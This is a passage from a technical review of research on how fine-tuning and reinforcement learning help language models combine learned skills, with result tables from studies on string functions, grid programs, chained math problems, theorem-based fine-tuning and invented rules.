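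The difference in training problems may explain much of this. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model on two-function problems, some of which it could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had at least three parts. If a model with no practice in combining almost never solves these, all eight outputs in nearly every group fail, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Their result therefore doesn't show that rewards on two-part problems would have failed. Their model was also much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and Anand also report a null result for reinforcement learning, and the choice of training tasks may matter there too.

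Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is a clear case of sharpening. In some problems the model must calculate a result, and in others it must find the unknown starting number. The first kind is easier to solve by working forwards, and the second by working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned one model on a random mixture of forward and backward solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned which method to use on which kind. Models that had seen only one method never discovered the other, and reached 58.3% (forward) and 50.8% (backward).

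### Separating the parts of a worked solution

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of what SFT and reinforcement learning each contribute. They assume that a chain of thought results from a hierarchy of hidden choices among reusable modules. Some modules are skills, such as reversing a string. Others are routing mechanisms, which determine where each intermediate result goes. For example, the third step of a solution might use only the result of the first step, or the results of the first two joined together.

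SFT examples contain all these modules, but usually in the same combinations. If reversing always follows sorting, a model can learn "sort, then reverse" as one block. Each problem may also have valid solutions that the examples never show, and Kong and colleagues prove that SFT data alone isn't enough to determine whether such solutions exist. If only those solutions show that two modules can be separated, the SFT data lacks that evidence.

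Reinforcement learning can supply that evidence if it meets two conditions. The model must sometimes produce the useful choice by itself, and outputs with that choice must succeed more often than outputs without it. Let p be the share of outputs that contain the choice, Δ the difference in success rate, and P the overall success rate. Among correct outputs, the share is larger by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{P}$$

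For example, suppose a model makes the choice in 10% of its outputs. Those outputs are correct half the time, and the others are correct 10% of the time. Then 14% of all outputs are correct, and the choice appears in about 36% of the correct ones. If p is 0, the increase is also 0, which fits the failure of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second model if that model never chained parts correctly.

The theory also assumes that different modules leave different marks in the text and that each situation allows only a few sensible next choices. Otherwise, nobody could infer the hidden modules from the solutions. A new combination also needs what Kong and colleagues call local witnesses, meaning that training must have shown a compatible way to join the modules wherever they meet. These conditions make it possible to identify and recombine the modules, but they don't guarantee that GRPO will make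 a Transformer do so.

To check the theory, Kong and colleagues used 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and added ten routing mechanisms. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions with three functions, then tested it on new combinations of four:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on three functions | 42.6% |

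In a related test, a model trained only on three-function problems also scored 43.7 points higher on single functions than with SFT alone, which is good evidence that it had separated the individual functions. When the researchers removed eight functions from reinforcement learning, adding them back in isolation did little to improve accuracy on deeper combinations, but adding back combinations that used them largely restored it.

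Single-function training gained ten points in Kong and colleagues' experiment but almost nothing in Yuan and colleagues', probably because Kong and colleagues' model had already seen functions combined during SFT. Once a model can chain steps to some extent, making each step more accurate improves the whole chain. This would also explain the gains Wang and colleagues found.

Models did best on new combinations when SFT and reinforcement learning used entirely different sets of combinations, and worst when SFT had already covered everything in the reinforcement learning set. SFT still had to include every function. When SFT left out four functions, accuracy on new three-function combinations after reinforcement learning was 36%, compared with 55% when it included them all.

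These results support the proposed division of labour, but the theory does not explain one important finding. The formula describes which choices become more common among a model's correct outputs, and rejection fine-tuning trains on exactly those outputs. Rejection fine-tuning should therefore also teach a model to separate and recombine the parts, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiment it hardly did. Abdulsalam and colleagues' account, in which GRPO also learns from the wrong outputs, could explain the difference. A direct test would be to train Kong and colleagues' fine-tuned model with rejection fine-tuning on the same new combinations and count how many invalid steps it copies.

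## What the training tasks must contain

Yuan and colleagues' model learned to nest string functions through reinforcement learning, but the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had fine-tuned only on single problems gained nothing from it. The method alone therefore can't explain the difference. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, from November 2026, Ma and Anand kept the method fixed and varied the fine-tuning examples. Their models learned almost nothing about combining from examples that look like combinations but have a one-step solution.

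### Two mirrorings and a rotation

Ma and Anand's models write short programs that transform grids of colored cells, stored as whole numbers. The prompt shows three input grids with their outputs, and the model has to find a program that also works on at least 22 other pairs. The programming language has 119 functions. A typical program is:

- `hupscale(rot90(I), width(I))`: rotate the input I by 90 degrees, then stretch it horizontally by a factor equal to the width of I

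This program uses three functions but has depth two, because `rot90` and `width` both act directly on the input.

Some programs are deeper than they need to be. Mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom takes two functions:

- 1 2 / 3 4 → 2 1 / 4 3 → 4 3 / 2 1

A single rotation by 180 degrees gives the same result on every grid. Ma and Anand call a program structurally reducible if a shallower program computes the same function.

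Even if a program has no shallower equivalent, one of its steps can have no visible effect in the examples. Suppose a program mirrors a row and then changes every 1 to a 5. It turns the row 1 2 1 into 5 2 5, but so does a program that only changes the 1s. The row 1 2 3 distinguishes the two, because the full program gives 3 2 5 and the shortcut gives 5 2 3. A prompt is observationally reducible if a shallower program fits all of its example pairs.

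To find structurally reducible programs, the researchers ran each candidate on 29 varied grids and compared its outputs with those of 587 single-function programs and large samples of deeper ones. For each prompt, they then chose three grids that ruled out as many single-function explanations as possible. As a check, they tested 500 of the depth-two training programs on 1,029 grids and found only two that a single function could replace.

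They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 single-function programs and 100 programs of depth two, then tested it on 500 new tasks that required depth two. These are the pass@64 scores in percent:

| Depth-two training programs | Grids chosen to rule out shortcuts | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Reducible | 0.6 | 0.1 |

(The 18.3% leaves out one of seven training runs, which failed to converge. With it, the average is 16.4%.)

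The model imitated nested programs in all four conditions, so practice at writing one function inside another was not enough. In a reducible example, the grids don't require the second function. However, if reducible programs mostly use mirrors, rotations and other functions that merge easily, the model may also have seen too few of the functions in the test, which could explain part of the gap.

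The scores are also low in absolute terms. Even the best version solved only about 2% of the tasks on its first try.

### What reducible examples add

Pass@64 rose steadily with more irreducible examples, reaching 33.6% with 250. Model size mattered less. With 250 examples, Qwen3-4B scored 29.6% and Qwen3-32B scored 36.6%.

Ma and Anand also replaced some of the 100 irreducible examples with reducible ones and watched the score fall, which they describe as contamination. But replacing examples also leaves fewer good ones. Their other runs show how the model does with the good ones alone:

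| Irreducible examples | Pass@64 without reducible examples | Pass@64 with reducible examples added to make 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The two columns differ no more than repeated runs of the same condition do. Reducible examples therefore seem to neither help nor harm, and a fine-tuning set is about as useful as its irreducible examples alone.

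It is less certain that the model learned to combine functions in new ways. The model solved tasks with 139 of the 427 different pairs of functions in the test, which the researchers take as evidence that it had not memorized pairs. But 250 training programs can easily contain 139 pairs. A score for pairs that never occurred in training would be better evidence.

The researchers tried the same idea on ordinary questions from HotpotQA, which are meant to require facts from two passages. They counted a question as reducible if one passage covered nearly all of its words. After fine-tuning on 500 irreducible questions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.791 on new irreducible questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. It scored 0.752 after training on 500 reducible questions and 0.733 after training on questions about a single passage. This ranking fits the grid results,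 but the classification is rough. When the researchers gave a model only the passage containing the answer, it did no worse on either kind of question, so many of the "irreducible" questions did not need both passages.

### Each depth needs its own examples

Training at one depth helped little at the next. After fine-tuning on 250 depth-two programs, the model scored 2.2% pass@64 on depth-three tasks. Adding 250 depth-three examples to the original mixture worked better, raising the depth-three score from 1.0% to 9.2%, but doubling their number raised it only to 10.6%. The same 250 examples raised the depth-four score from 0.9% to 2.3%.

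Transfer in the other direction was somewhat stronger. A model fine-tuned only on 250 depth-three programs solved 6.0% of depth-two tasks, presumably because every depth-three program contains a depth-two program.

### Rewards after fine-tuning

Ma and Anand then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a program that worked on all the held-out grids. A model trained only on single functions still solved no genuine depth-two tasks. In 39% of the test tasks, the outermost function had never appeared in its training, so failure there is unsurprising, but it also failed on the other 61%.

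When the model had first learned from 100 irreducible depth-two examples, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points. The gain shrank with more tries and was no longer detectable at 512 tries. After 250 examples, GRPO made no detectable difference at any number of tries. Increasing the examples from 100 to 250 raised pass@64 by about 15 points, far more than adding reinforcement learning did.

One reason may be a lack of rewards. The researchers sampled 64 programs per task, and pass@64 was about 20%, so for roughly four tasks in five none of the programs was correct. They tried two kinds of partial credit. One rewarded programs in which some part reproduced an intermediate result of the reference program. The share of attempts that earned this credit rose from 18% to 36%, but the model solved no more tasks. The other rewarded programs for the share of grids they got right. Single-function attempts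 fell from 79% of the model's failures to none, but again it solved no more tasks.

In a run that used only depth-two tasks, GRPO raised first-try accuracy from 2% to 11%, but pass@64 fell from 24% to 18%. The researchers treat this as a failure, which is right if the question is whether the model gained new abilities.

### Why the string functions gave a different result

Yuan and colleagues saw reinforcement learning on two functions carry over to three and four, which Ma and Anand never saw. Their experiments differ in at least four ways:

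| Difference | String functions | Grid programs | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | The model works through the steps in writing | The model writes only the program | Scripted reasoning didn't help; free reasoning untested |
| What the prompt reveals | Which functions to apply, and in what order | Only inputs and outputs | Untested |
| Prior skill | About 116,000 examples of 25 functions, and probably nested calls in pretraining | 450 single-function examples, and no ability before fine-tuning | Untested in the grid task |
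| Success before rewards | Some two-function problems | Under 2% of depth-two attempts | Supported elsewhere, but not sufficient |

To test visible reasoning, Ma and Anand added scripted explanations to the target outputs. With 250 examples, these lowered pass@64 from 32.8% to 23.0% or 25.6%, depending on the script. The explanations often described the grids incorrectly or named a different function from the one the program used. GRPO then added three to four points, but both models still scored below the one without explanations. These results don't rule out a benefit from reasoning that a model develops for itself, with room to try a program, check it and start again.

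Ma and Anand favor prior skill as the explanation. A language model has read a great deal of code with nested function calls, but Qwen3-8B could do nothing in the grid language before fine-tuning. They did not test this by giving a model more practice with single functions and repeating the experiment.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined how much success a model needs before rewards can work. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 47120 gives 71204 and then 01204. Qu fine-tuned small models on the two operations separately, gave some of them a few examples that mixed both, and then applied GRPO. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on new sequences of two to four operations, in percent:

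| Fine-tuning | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before GRPO | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| The same, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

The first model performed each operation perfectly on its own, but GRPO never began to improve it. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed in the same way. Gemma-3-1B improved without any mixed examples. According to its training log, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough for GRPO to work with.

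But a lack of early successes doesn't fully explain the grid result. Another of Qu's models was trained on F by itself, but on G only in 300 mixed examples. Before GRPO, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, less often than Ma and Anand's model, yet GRPO raised its pass@64 from 3.3% to 37.6%.

The more likely explanation is therefore the information given in the prompt, though nobody has tested this. A model can solve every string-function or digit problem by carrying out the operations in order, so once it learns to do this from a few successes, it can do the same on the rest. In the grid task, the model has to work out which functions to use each time, and finding one program may not help it much with the next. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a model the program for each grid problem and asking only for the output grid.

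### A warm-up on combinations

If training on rewards requires occasional success, a little SFT on combinations should help most where success is rarest. *Compositional Self-Improvement* tested this on a version of Yuan and colleagues' string task. A small Transformer that had learned chains of one and two functions had to solve chains of five. With GRPO alone, it stayed at 0% through 80 million generated tokens because it never produced a correct chain to reward.

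For the warm-up, the researchers had the model apply one function at a time, feeding each answer into the next step, and joined its answers into 512 complete solutions. Only 77% of these were correct. After a short round of SFT on the 512 solutions, GRPO brought the model to 19.2% with half as many tokens.

They ran the same comparison with Qwen3.5-2B on Python programs that apply three functions in sequence. Here GRPO alone made progress, reaching 54.3%. With the SFT warm-up, it reached 55.6% using half the tokens, so SFT made learning more efficient but wasn't necessary.

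### Single operations and sequences

The grid and digit experiments suggest that practice on separate skills is poor preparation for combining them. He and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on data structures, comparing training on single operations with training on sequences. They distinguish three ways in which the steps of a task can depend on one another:

- Single-skill chain: the model repeats one operation, such as inserting several numbers into a list one after another.
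- Multi-skill chain: the model switches between operations, such as inserting and deleting.
- Branch-merge graph: the model solves separate parts and then joins the results. For example, to build a tree of sums for the list 2, 5, 3, 4, it adds up each half (7 and 7) and then combines them (14).

Each step in a chain needs only the current state of the list, but a step in a branch-merge graph may need a result the model wrote much earlier.

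Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on lists and other structures with 5 to 10 elements and tested on structures with up to 30. Training on single operations usually improved single operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest on branching tasks. Every model did the separate steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the one trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the lists grew. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains.

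Both kinds of training ran for the same number of training steps, but each sequence contains 5 to 10 operations, so the model trained on sequences got several times as much practice. That could explain some of its advantage, but probably not the collapse on branching tasks, where there was little left to gain from more practice on single operations.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails. Let ε be its error rate on single operations as they occur in training. For a task with T steps,

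$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

A situation c is an operation together with its input. Its share of the single-operation training data is q(c), and μ_t(c) is its share at step t of a sequence if the model has made no earlier mistakes.

Suppose that ε is 2% and a sequence has ten steps. If every situation is as common in sequences as in training, C is 10 and the model fails at most 20% of the time, a limit that reflects only compounding errors. Now suppose that one situation makes up 5% of the training data but 20% of the steps in sequences, perhaps because repeated insertions produce long lists. C rises to at least 10 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 40, and the limit on the failure rate rises to at least 80% because training covers that situation too thinly. In a branching task, the model may also have to choose among several steps that are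 ready at once. Single-operation training never presents that choice, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The reverse direction is easier because the first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails on 10% of sequences can get at most 10% of first steps wrong.

The argument shows only that skill with single operations does not guarantee skill with sequences. A model that applied the right rule in every situation would also handle rare ones, so the evidence that these models did not learn such a rule comes from the experiments.

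He and colleagues trained models on the same sequences with SFT and with GRPO. GRPO did better on longer sequences, but the two models learned from different text. The SFT model imitated templates that state the operation and the updated structure after every step, while the GRPO model developed its own solutions. Hou and colleagues found that this difference in the text can account for most of the gap between the methods. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from the GRPO model would be a fairer comparison.

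A pilot study on software tools gave a similar result. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on requests that need one function call did poorly on requests that need several, while training on requests that need several helped with both kinds. However, the multi-call requests are a weaker test of composition. For example, looking up the weather in three cities takes three calls, but none of them uses the result of another.

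### Chained mathematics problems

Ordinary problem sets contain few tasks that are certain to require a combination, but researchers can build them, as in this chain from *Composition-RL* (February 2026):

- Problem 1 asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7, which the new problem calls X.
- Problem 2 contains the number 1. The new problem replaces it with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than X.

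The model sees neither X nor Y and earns a reward only for the final answer. In principle it could guess Y and skip the first problem, but only 0.43% of the solutions that the researchers analyzed reached the correct final answer with a wrong value for X. In Ma and Anand's terms, these chains are very nearly irreducible.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on several sets of problems and averaged its scores on six benchmarks of ordinary mathematics, science and general knowledge:

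| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single problems | 28.1 |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8 |
| Linked problems, with the first answer given | 28.0 |
| Chains of two | 30.3 |
| Chains of three | 29.8 |

Giving the model the first answer makes a chain reducible, and doing so removed the whole gain. But it also makes the chain easier, and GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every attempt at it is correct. With single problems, the model soon got all eight attempts right on about 75% of the training set. If it solves each of two problems 90% of the time, all eight attempts succeed 43% of the time on either problem alone, but only 19% of the time on the chain. Chains may therefore help because they are harder, rather than because they teach the model to combine.

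Chains of three were no better than chains of two when the model trained on them alone, but they helped as a later stage. A model that moved from single problems to chains of two averaged 34.4%, and a further stage with chains of three raised that to 36.4%. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 23.3% to 33.0% and then 37.9%. Each stage also added training time, so the longer chains may not account for all of the improvement.

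Bigger models gained more, up to 11.5 points for one with 30 billion parameters when both training sets had 12,000 problems. But that model scored only 29.2% after ordinary training, well below the 37.5% of a 14-billion-parameter model, so its baseline may have been unusually weak.

### Shapes that models learn late

Tasks of the same depth can still differ in difficulty, as Park and colleagues found in Countdown. For each shape of expression, they calculated how often the model's answer was correct when it used that shape. These are the results for four numbers after GRPO:

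| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (a + b) ÷ (c − d) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (a + b × c) ÷ d | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | a ÷ (b − c ÷ d) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Left-heavy and right-heavy expressions both have depth three. Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy ones are harder because a model writes from left to right, so it must write "a ÷ (" before it has worked out what to divide by. The 7-billion-parameter model had largely overcome this problem. With subtraction in place of the final division, it did slightly better on right-heavy expressions than on left-heavy ones (86% and 84%). Models trained with SFT learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty depends on the training method as well as the task.

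Random problems rarely give practice on the hard shapes. A common way of generating Countdown problems can produce a + b + c + d in 120 equivalent forms but a ÷ (b − c ÷ d) in only one. It also discards results outside 1 to 99, which makes multiplication and division about a tenth as common as addition and subtraction. Park and colleagues avoided this by choosing a shape first and then looking for numbers that fit. They propose adding a few hard shapes later in training but have not tested this.

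### Parts that appear only alone

A training set can contain every primitive and many combinations and still leave a gap if some primitives never occur inside a combination. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Qwen3.5-2B learned 119 text-processing commands one at a time. It then practiced joining them into pipelines, such as `head -5 | sort -r`, which takes the first five lines and sorts them in reverse. The training pipelines used only 89 of the commands. On new pipelines of two to six commands, the model's accuracy was:

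- 88% if all the commands had appeared in training pipelines
- 73% if one had not
- 46% if none had

The model could still write the other 30 commands correctly on their own. SCAN's "jump" split poses the same problem. A pretrained model handles it much better than Lake and Baroni's network did, but it still loses some accuracy on each command it has never combined.

A model can have a gap of this kind and still score high on average. In another task, a small Transformer had to find the longest run of one repeated digit in a string. The researchers made long training strings by joining two short ones and took the longer of the two runs as the answer. Joining can create a longer run than either half contains, as when 01111 and 11200 form a run of six 1s, so they filtered out all such cases to keep the answers correct. The model then scored 97.6% on strings of 11 to 83 digits. But when a run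 crossed the middle of a string and was three digits longer than any run in either half, its accuracy was close to zero.

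## Training on stated rules

A SCAN target such as JUMP JUMP LTURN lists actions without stating the rules behind them. Several research groups have kept supervised fine-tuning but changed the targets. In some of this work, the target gives a rule and the conditions for using it, and in the rest it is a program that a computer then runs.

### Two errors in applying theorems

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT on solved mathematics problems mostly teaches a model which words tend to accompany which solution steps, and that this leads to two errors.

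Premise oversight means applying a theorem when its conditions don't hold. The Pythagorean theorem requires a right angle, so Peng and colleagues asked models whether it applies to a triangle with a given angle B, and varied B. They also tried a misleading version of the question that included the words "right angle" even when B was not 90°. The models were highly sensitive to those words and still leaned towards using the theorem in some cases where it doesn't apply.

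Conclusion misassignment means attaching a theorem's conclusion to the wrong object. In the test for this error, O is the centre of a circle, AC is a diameter, B is another point on the circle, and the line AP is tangent to the circle at A. Only two of the tested angles, OAP and ABC, are right angles. The models also tended to treat angles such as BAP and BCO as right angles, and ordinary SFT made this worse.

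### One theorem, then two

Theorem-SFT, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, trains a model on descriptions of theorems instead of solved problems. They divide a theorem into its conditions, a mapping from its roles to the objects in a problem, and its execution, which produces the conclusion. Take the theorem that a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact. For the circle above, the three fields would be roughly:

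- Conditions: a line touches a circle at exactly one point, and a radius ends at that point.
- Mapping: the centre is O, the point of contact is A, and the tangent is AP, so the radius is OA.
- Execution: the angle between the radius and the tangent is 90°, so angle OAP is 90°.

Checking the conditions would keep a model from applying the theorem to a line that cuts the circle twice, and following the mapping would keep it from concluding that angle BAP is 90°, because AB is not a radius.

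The training data also include over 8,000 chains of two to five theorems, in which each conclusion helps to meet the conditions of the next theorem. A chain could continue the example like this:

- Conditions: the triangle has a right angle. The tangent theorem has just established this for triangle OAP.
- Mapping: the right angle is at A, and the other two angles are at O and P.
- Execution: the other two angles add up to 90°, so if the angle at O is 50°, the angle at P is 40°.

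The target then presents the whole chain as a new theorem without specific numbers. In this example, the theorem would be that the angle at P is always 90° minus the angle at O. Each chain therefore gives the model one ready-made combination and an explanation of how its parts fit together. To find out whether the model learns from this to make other combinations, researchers would have to test it on pairs of theorems that no chain had joined.

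### Scores before and after

Peng and colleagues took about 6,400 theorems and techniques from the training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 3,800 from GeoQA, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. They compared Theorem-SFT with ordinary SFT on problems and their solutions. The table gives scores in percent on 500 MATH test problems and on GSM1K, a test of basic arithmetic:

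| Model | MATH-500: before | SFT | Theorem-SFT | GSM1K: before | SFT | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 73.9 | 64.2 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 41.4 |

Theorem-SFT also did better than ordinary SFT on four other tests, except that the smaller Llama scored 42.4% on LiveBench's mathematics problems after Theorem-SFT, compared with 45.4% after ordinary SFT.

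Theorem-SFT raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on GeoQA from 49.5% to 66.9%, although the training text contained no diagrams. The score reached 69.7% when training changed only the MLP layers, the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately. The 3-billion-parameter version did not improve with full Theorem-SFT (35.5%, against 36.0% before), but it scored 41.9% with MLP-only training.

Ordinary SFT often made these models worse, so it is a weak baseline. Ren and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a model on short human-written solutions. The gain over the original model is more informative. On MATH-500, that gain is 44 more problems solved for the smaller Llama and 24 for the larger one, each from a single training run.

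Theorem-SFT may avoid the decline simply because it doesn't retrain how a model answers problems. In the model that Peng and colleagues examined, ordinary SFT shifted the internal state at the end of a prompt by an average of 87% of its original size, compared with 28% for Theorem-SFT. On Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems, ordinary SFT lengthened the smaller Llama's average answer from 463 to 1,504 tokens, while Theorem-SFT raised it only to 482. These smaller changes could explain why Theorem-SFT does no harm, but not why it improves on the original model.

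The reductions in the two targeted errors don't clearly explain the improvement either. Per 100 MATH-500 answers, the smaller Llama's premise errors fell from 45.4 to 43.0 after Theorem-SFT, and its misassignments fell from 46.8 to 42.2. These reductions are small for a model that got 8.8 more answers right per 100, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because one answer can contain several errors. The descriptions might also help simply by reinforcing formulas the model had already learned.

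### What GPT-5 added

The procedure that Peng and colleagues describe contradicts their claim that both methods draw on the same knowledge and that Theorem-SFT only reorganizes it. GPT-5, a much stronger model, wrote the descriptions, and for single theorems its prompt supplied only the theorem's name. The definition, conditions, examples and counterexample therefore came from GPT-5, while the SFT baseline learned from the datasets' solutions. A fairer baseline would use GPT-5's solutions to the same problems.

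The prompt to GPT-5 also doesn't include an instruction to map roles to objects. In the published description of similar polygons, this mapping appears only in the worked examples, so it is unclear how much of the training text contains the mapping that the method is supposed to teach.

GPT-5 checked the material for mistakes, but both published chains contain the kind of error that Theorem-SFT targets. In one, point D lies on side BC of triangle ABC and BD is said to bisect the angle at B, which is impossible because BD runs along the side. The conclusion drawn is that the angle at A is twice angle BAD, but a bisector at B would halve the angle at B, not the one at A. The other chain uses the inscribed angle theorem for an angle that isn't inscribed, because one of its sides is a tangent. Its formula is still correct, since a different theorem covers that case. If such flaws are common,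 the gains can't depend on exact statements of how theorems combine.

A model can also reach correct answers through wrong steps. Peng and colleagues show the Theorem-SFT model solving (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. It expands the right-hand side incorrectly and gets an equation that x = 5 does not satisfy. It then factors that equation as if 5 were a root and gives the correct answers, 3, 5 and 7.

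None of the tests hold out particular combinations. Peng and colleagues don't record which theorems each test problem needs or whether a training chain had already joined them, and they don't report separate results for single theorems and chains. The method still trains the model to predict target text token by token, so the gains, if real, are evidence against blaming the SFT loss. But the gains are in mathematics, and evidence about composition would require a test such as leaving out from training every chain that joins two chosen theorems.

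### Reciting a rule and applying it

A model that can write a rule may still be unable to use it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on the code of 100 invented Python functions that the models could not have known, then asking for the functions' outputs without showing the code.

Training on the code alone achieved little. The model also needed practice on 100 other functions, for which it saw both the code and 30 worked examples of running it. This practice helped whether it came before or after training on the tested functions' code. When the practice came first, Qwen3-14B got 37% of answers right on functions it had seen only as code. After such practice, the model learned about as much from a new function's code as from up to 100 worked examples. Putting the code in the prompt was still more reliable than training on it.

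This may explain how Theorem-SFT can work without solved problems. An instruction-tuned Llama has presumably been trained on many examples of theorems being applied, so it has already learned how theorem statements relate to solutions. If a rule is written in an unfamiliar notation, a model might also need worked examples of other rules in that notation.

Stated rules can also correct a bias in the examples. Cook and colleagues invented several ciphers and trained GPT-4o on examples in which some shift values were much more common than others, and the model did worse on the rare values. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results across shift values, and combining the code with the uneven examples worked best. The stated rule reduced the model's dependence on familiar cases, but a new shift value is a simpler change than a new combination of rules.

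The researchers also defined functions that combine two others, such as `def Blorp(x): Zibble(Snurg(x))`. Models could run some combinations of functions that they had learned separately. The smaller models failed unless they wrote out the steps, while GPT-4o had some success without this. But the training data stated how to build each combination and included examples of running other combinations, so the models had to follow a given plan rather than devise one.

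### Applying a new rule twice

Even a model that applies a rule reliably may fail when it has to apply the rule again to the result. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, studied this with two invented rules for a fictional battery. In one of them, the usable charge falls as the current I rises:

$$Q_{\text{use}} = Q_{\text{nom}}\left(1 - k\sqrt{I/I_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Suppose the nominal charge is 15 ampere-hours, k is 1/6 and the reference current is 4 amperes. At 16 amperes, the usable charge is 15 × (1 − 2/6) = 10 ampere-hours. Fifteen minutes at that current uses 4 ampere-hours, or 40% of the usable charge, so a battery that started at 80% ends at 40%.

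All 128 training questions involve one period like this. The harder test has two in a row. For example, a battery with a nominal charge of 20 ampere-hours starts at 70%:

- 35 minutes at 9 amperes: the usable charge is 15 and the battery delivers 5.25, so it falls by 35 points to 35%.
- 15 minutes at 16 amperes: the usable charge is now 13.33 and the battery delivers 4, so it falls by 30 points to 5%.

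The other rule concerns voltage, and its harder questions also require two uses in a row. No question combines the two rules.

MiniCPM5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote its own solutions to the training questions. In one version of the experiment its prompt contained a sheet with the rules. In the other it contained the same sheet and a worked solution to the question. Xu kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them, with the sheet and the worked solution removed from the prompt. (In a control that kept the sheet in the prompt during training, the model scored 0% on the practised type of question once the sheet was gone, presumably because it had never needed to store the rules.)

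Xu repeated the experiment with a second set of solutions for each version. The sheet-only version always trained for six passes through the data. The scores are in percent:

| Solutions and test values | Passes, worked-solution version | One use: sheet only | One use: worked solution | Two uses: sheet only | Two uses: worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, familiar values | 6 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
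| First set, new values | 6 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 23.6 |
| First set, familiar values | 10 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 59.0 | 42.7 |
| Second set, familiar values | 6 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 31.2 |
| Second set, familiar values | 10 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 45.8 | 39.6 |

With new values, the two versions apply a rule once equally well, but the sheet-only version is more than twice as good at applying it twice. Someone who checked only the practised type of question might well choose the worked solutions, because they took the model 42% fewer tokens to write per usable training target.

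Some of the gap comes from a difference in the amount of training. The targets written with a worked solution are shorter, so ten passes through them contain about as many tokens as six passes through the others. With ten passes, the gap falls to 16.3 points for the first set and 6.2 for the second. The smaller gap could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −6.3 to 18.8 points. Each comparison also uses only 48 two-step questions, so the size of the effect after equal training is uncertain.

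Every training solution in both versions wrote out the rule in symbols. Yet on questions with two currents, models trained on either version answered about 40% of the time as if the battery were an ordinary one with constant capacity. They had used the new rule in 89% of their answers about a single current, so they seem to have partly tied the rule to that type of question. Including a rule in the target therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be able to reuse it.

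Xu could not establish why worked solutions made this worse. The targets written with them were shorter, contained less checking and usually mentioned the worked solution. The trained models still mentioned a worked solution in 76–85% of their answers, although they were no longer given one.

Xu also tried training directly on statements of the rules. After two passes through its own explanations and then two passes of practice, the model scored 48% on single-use questions, compared with 64% after four passes of practice. About 37% of the explanations contained a mistake, so correct explanations might have worked better. Practice didn't teach the model to state the rules; after six passes, it never stated either rule when asked, in nine attempts. With the rule sheet in its prompt, the original model correctly answered 98% of the questions with new values, so none of this training may be necessary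 when the rules can stay in the prompt.

### Programs as targets

If the target is a program, a computer carries out the rule. A model that correctly writes f(g(x)) can't make an arithmetic mistake in g, and the program works for any input its functions accept. The model still has to choose and connect the functions correctly. Cook and colleagues found that models learned procedures better from code than from equivalent descriptions in English, although the difference was smaller for larger models.

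Program targets don't prevent copying, however. Qiu and colleagues found that models reused familiar fragments on GeoQuery and the calendar dataset, where the targets are already queries and programs. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a model trained to write command pipelines lost accuracy on commands that had appeared only on their own in its training data.

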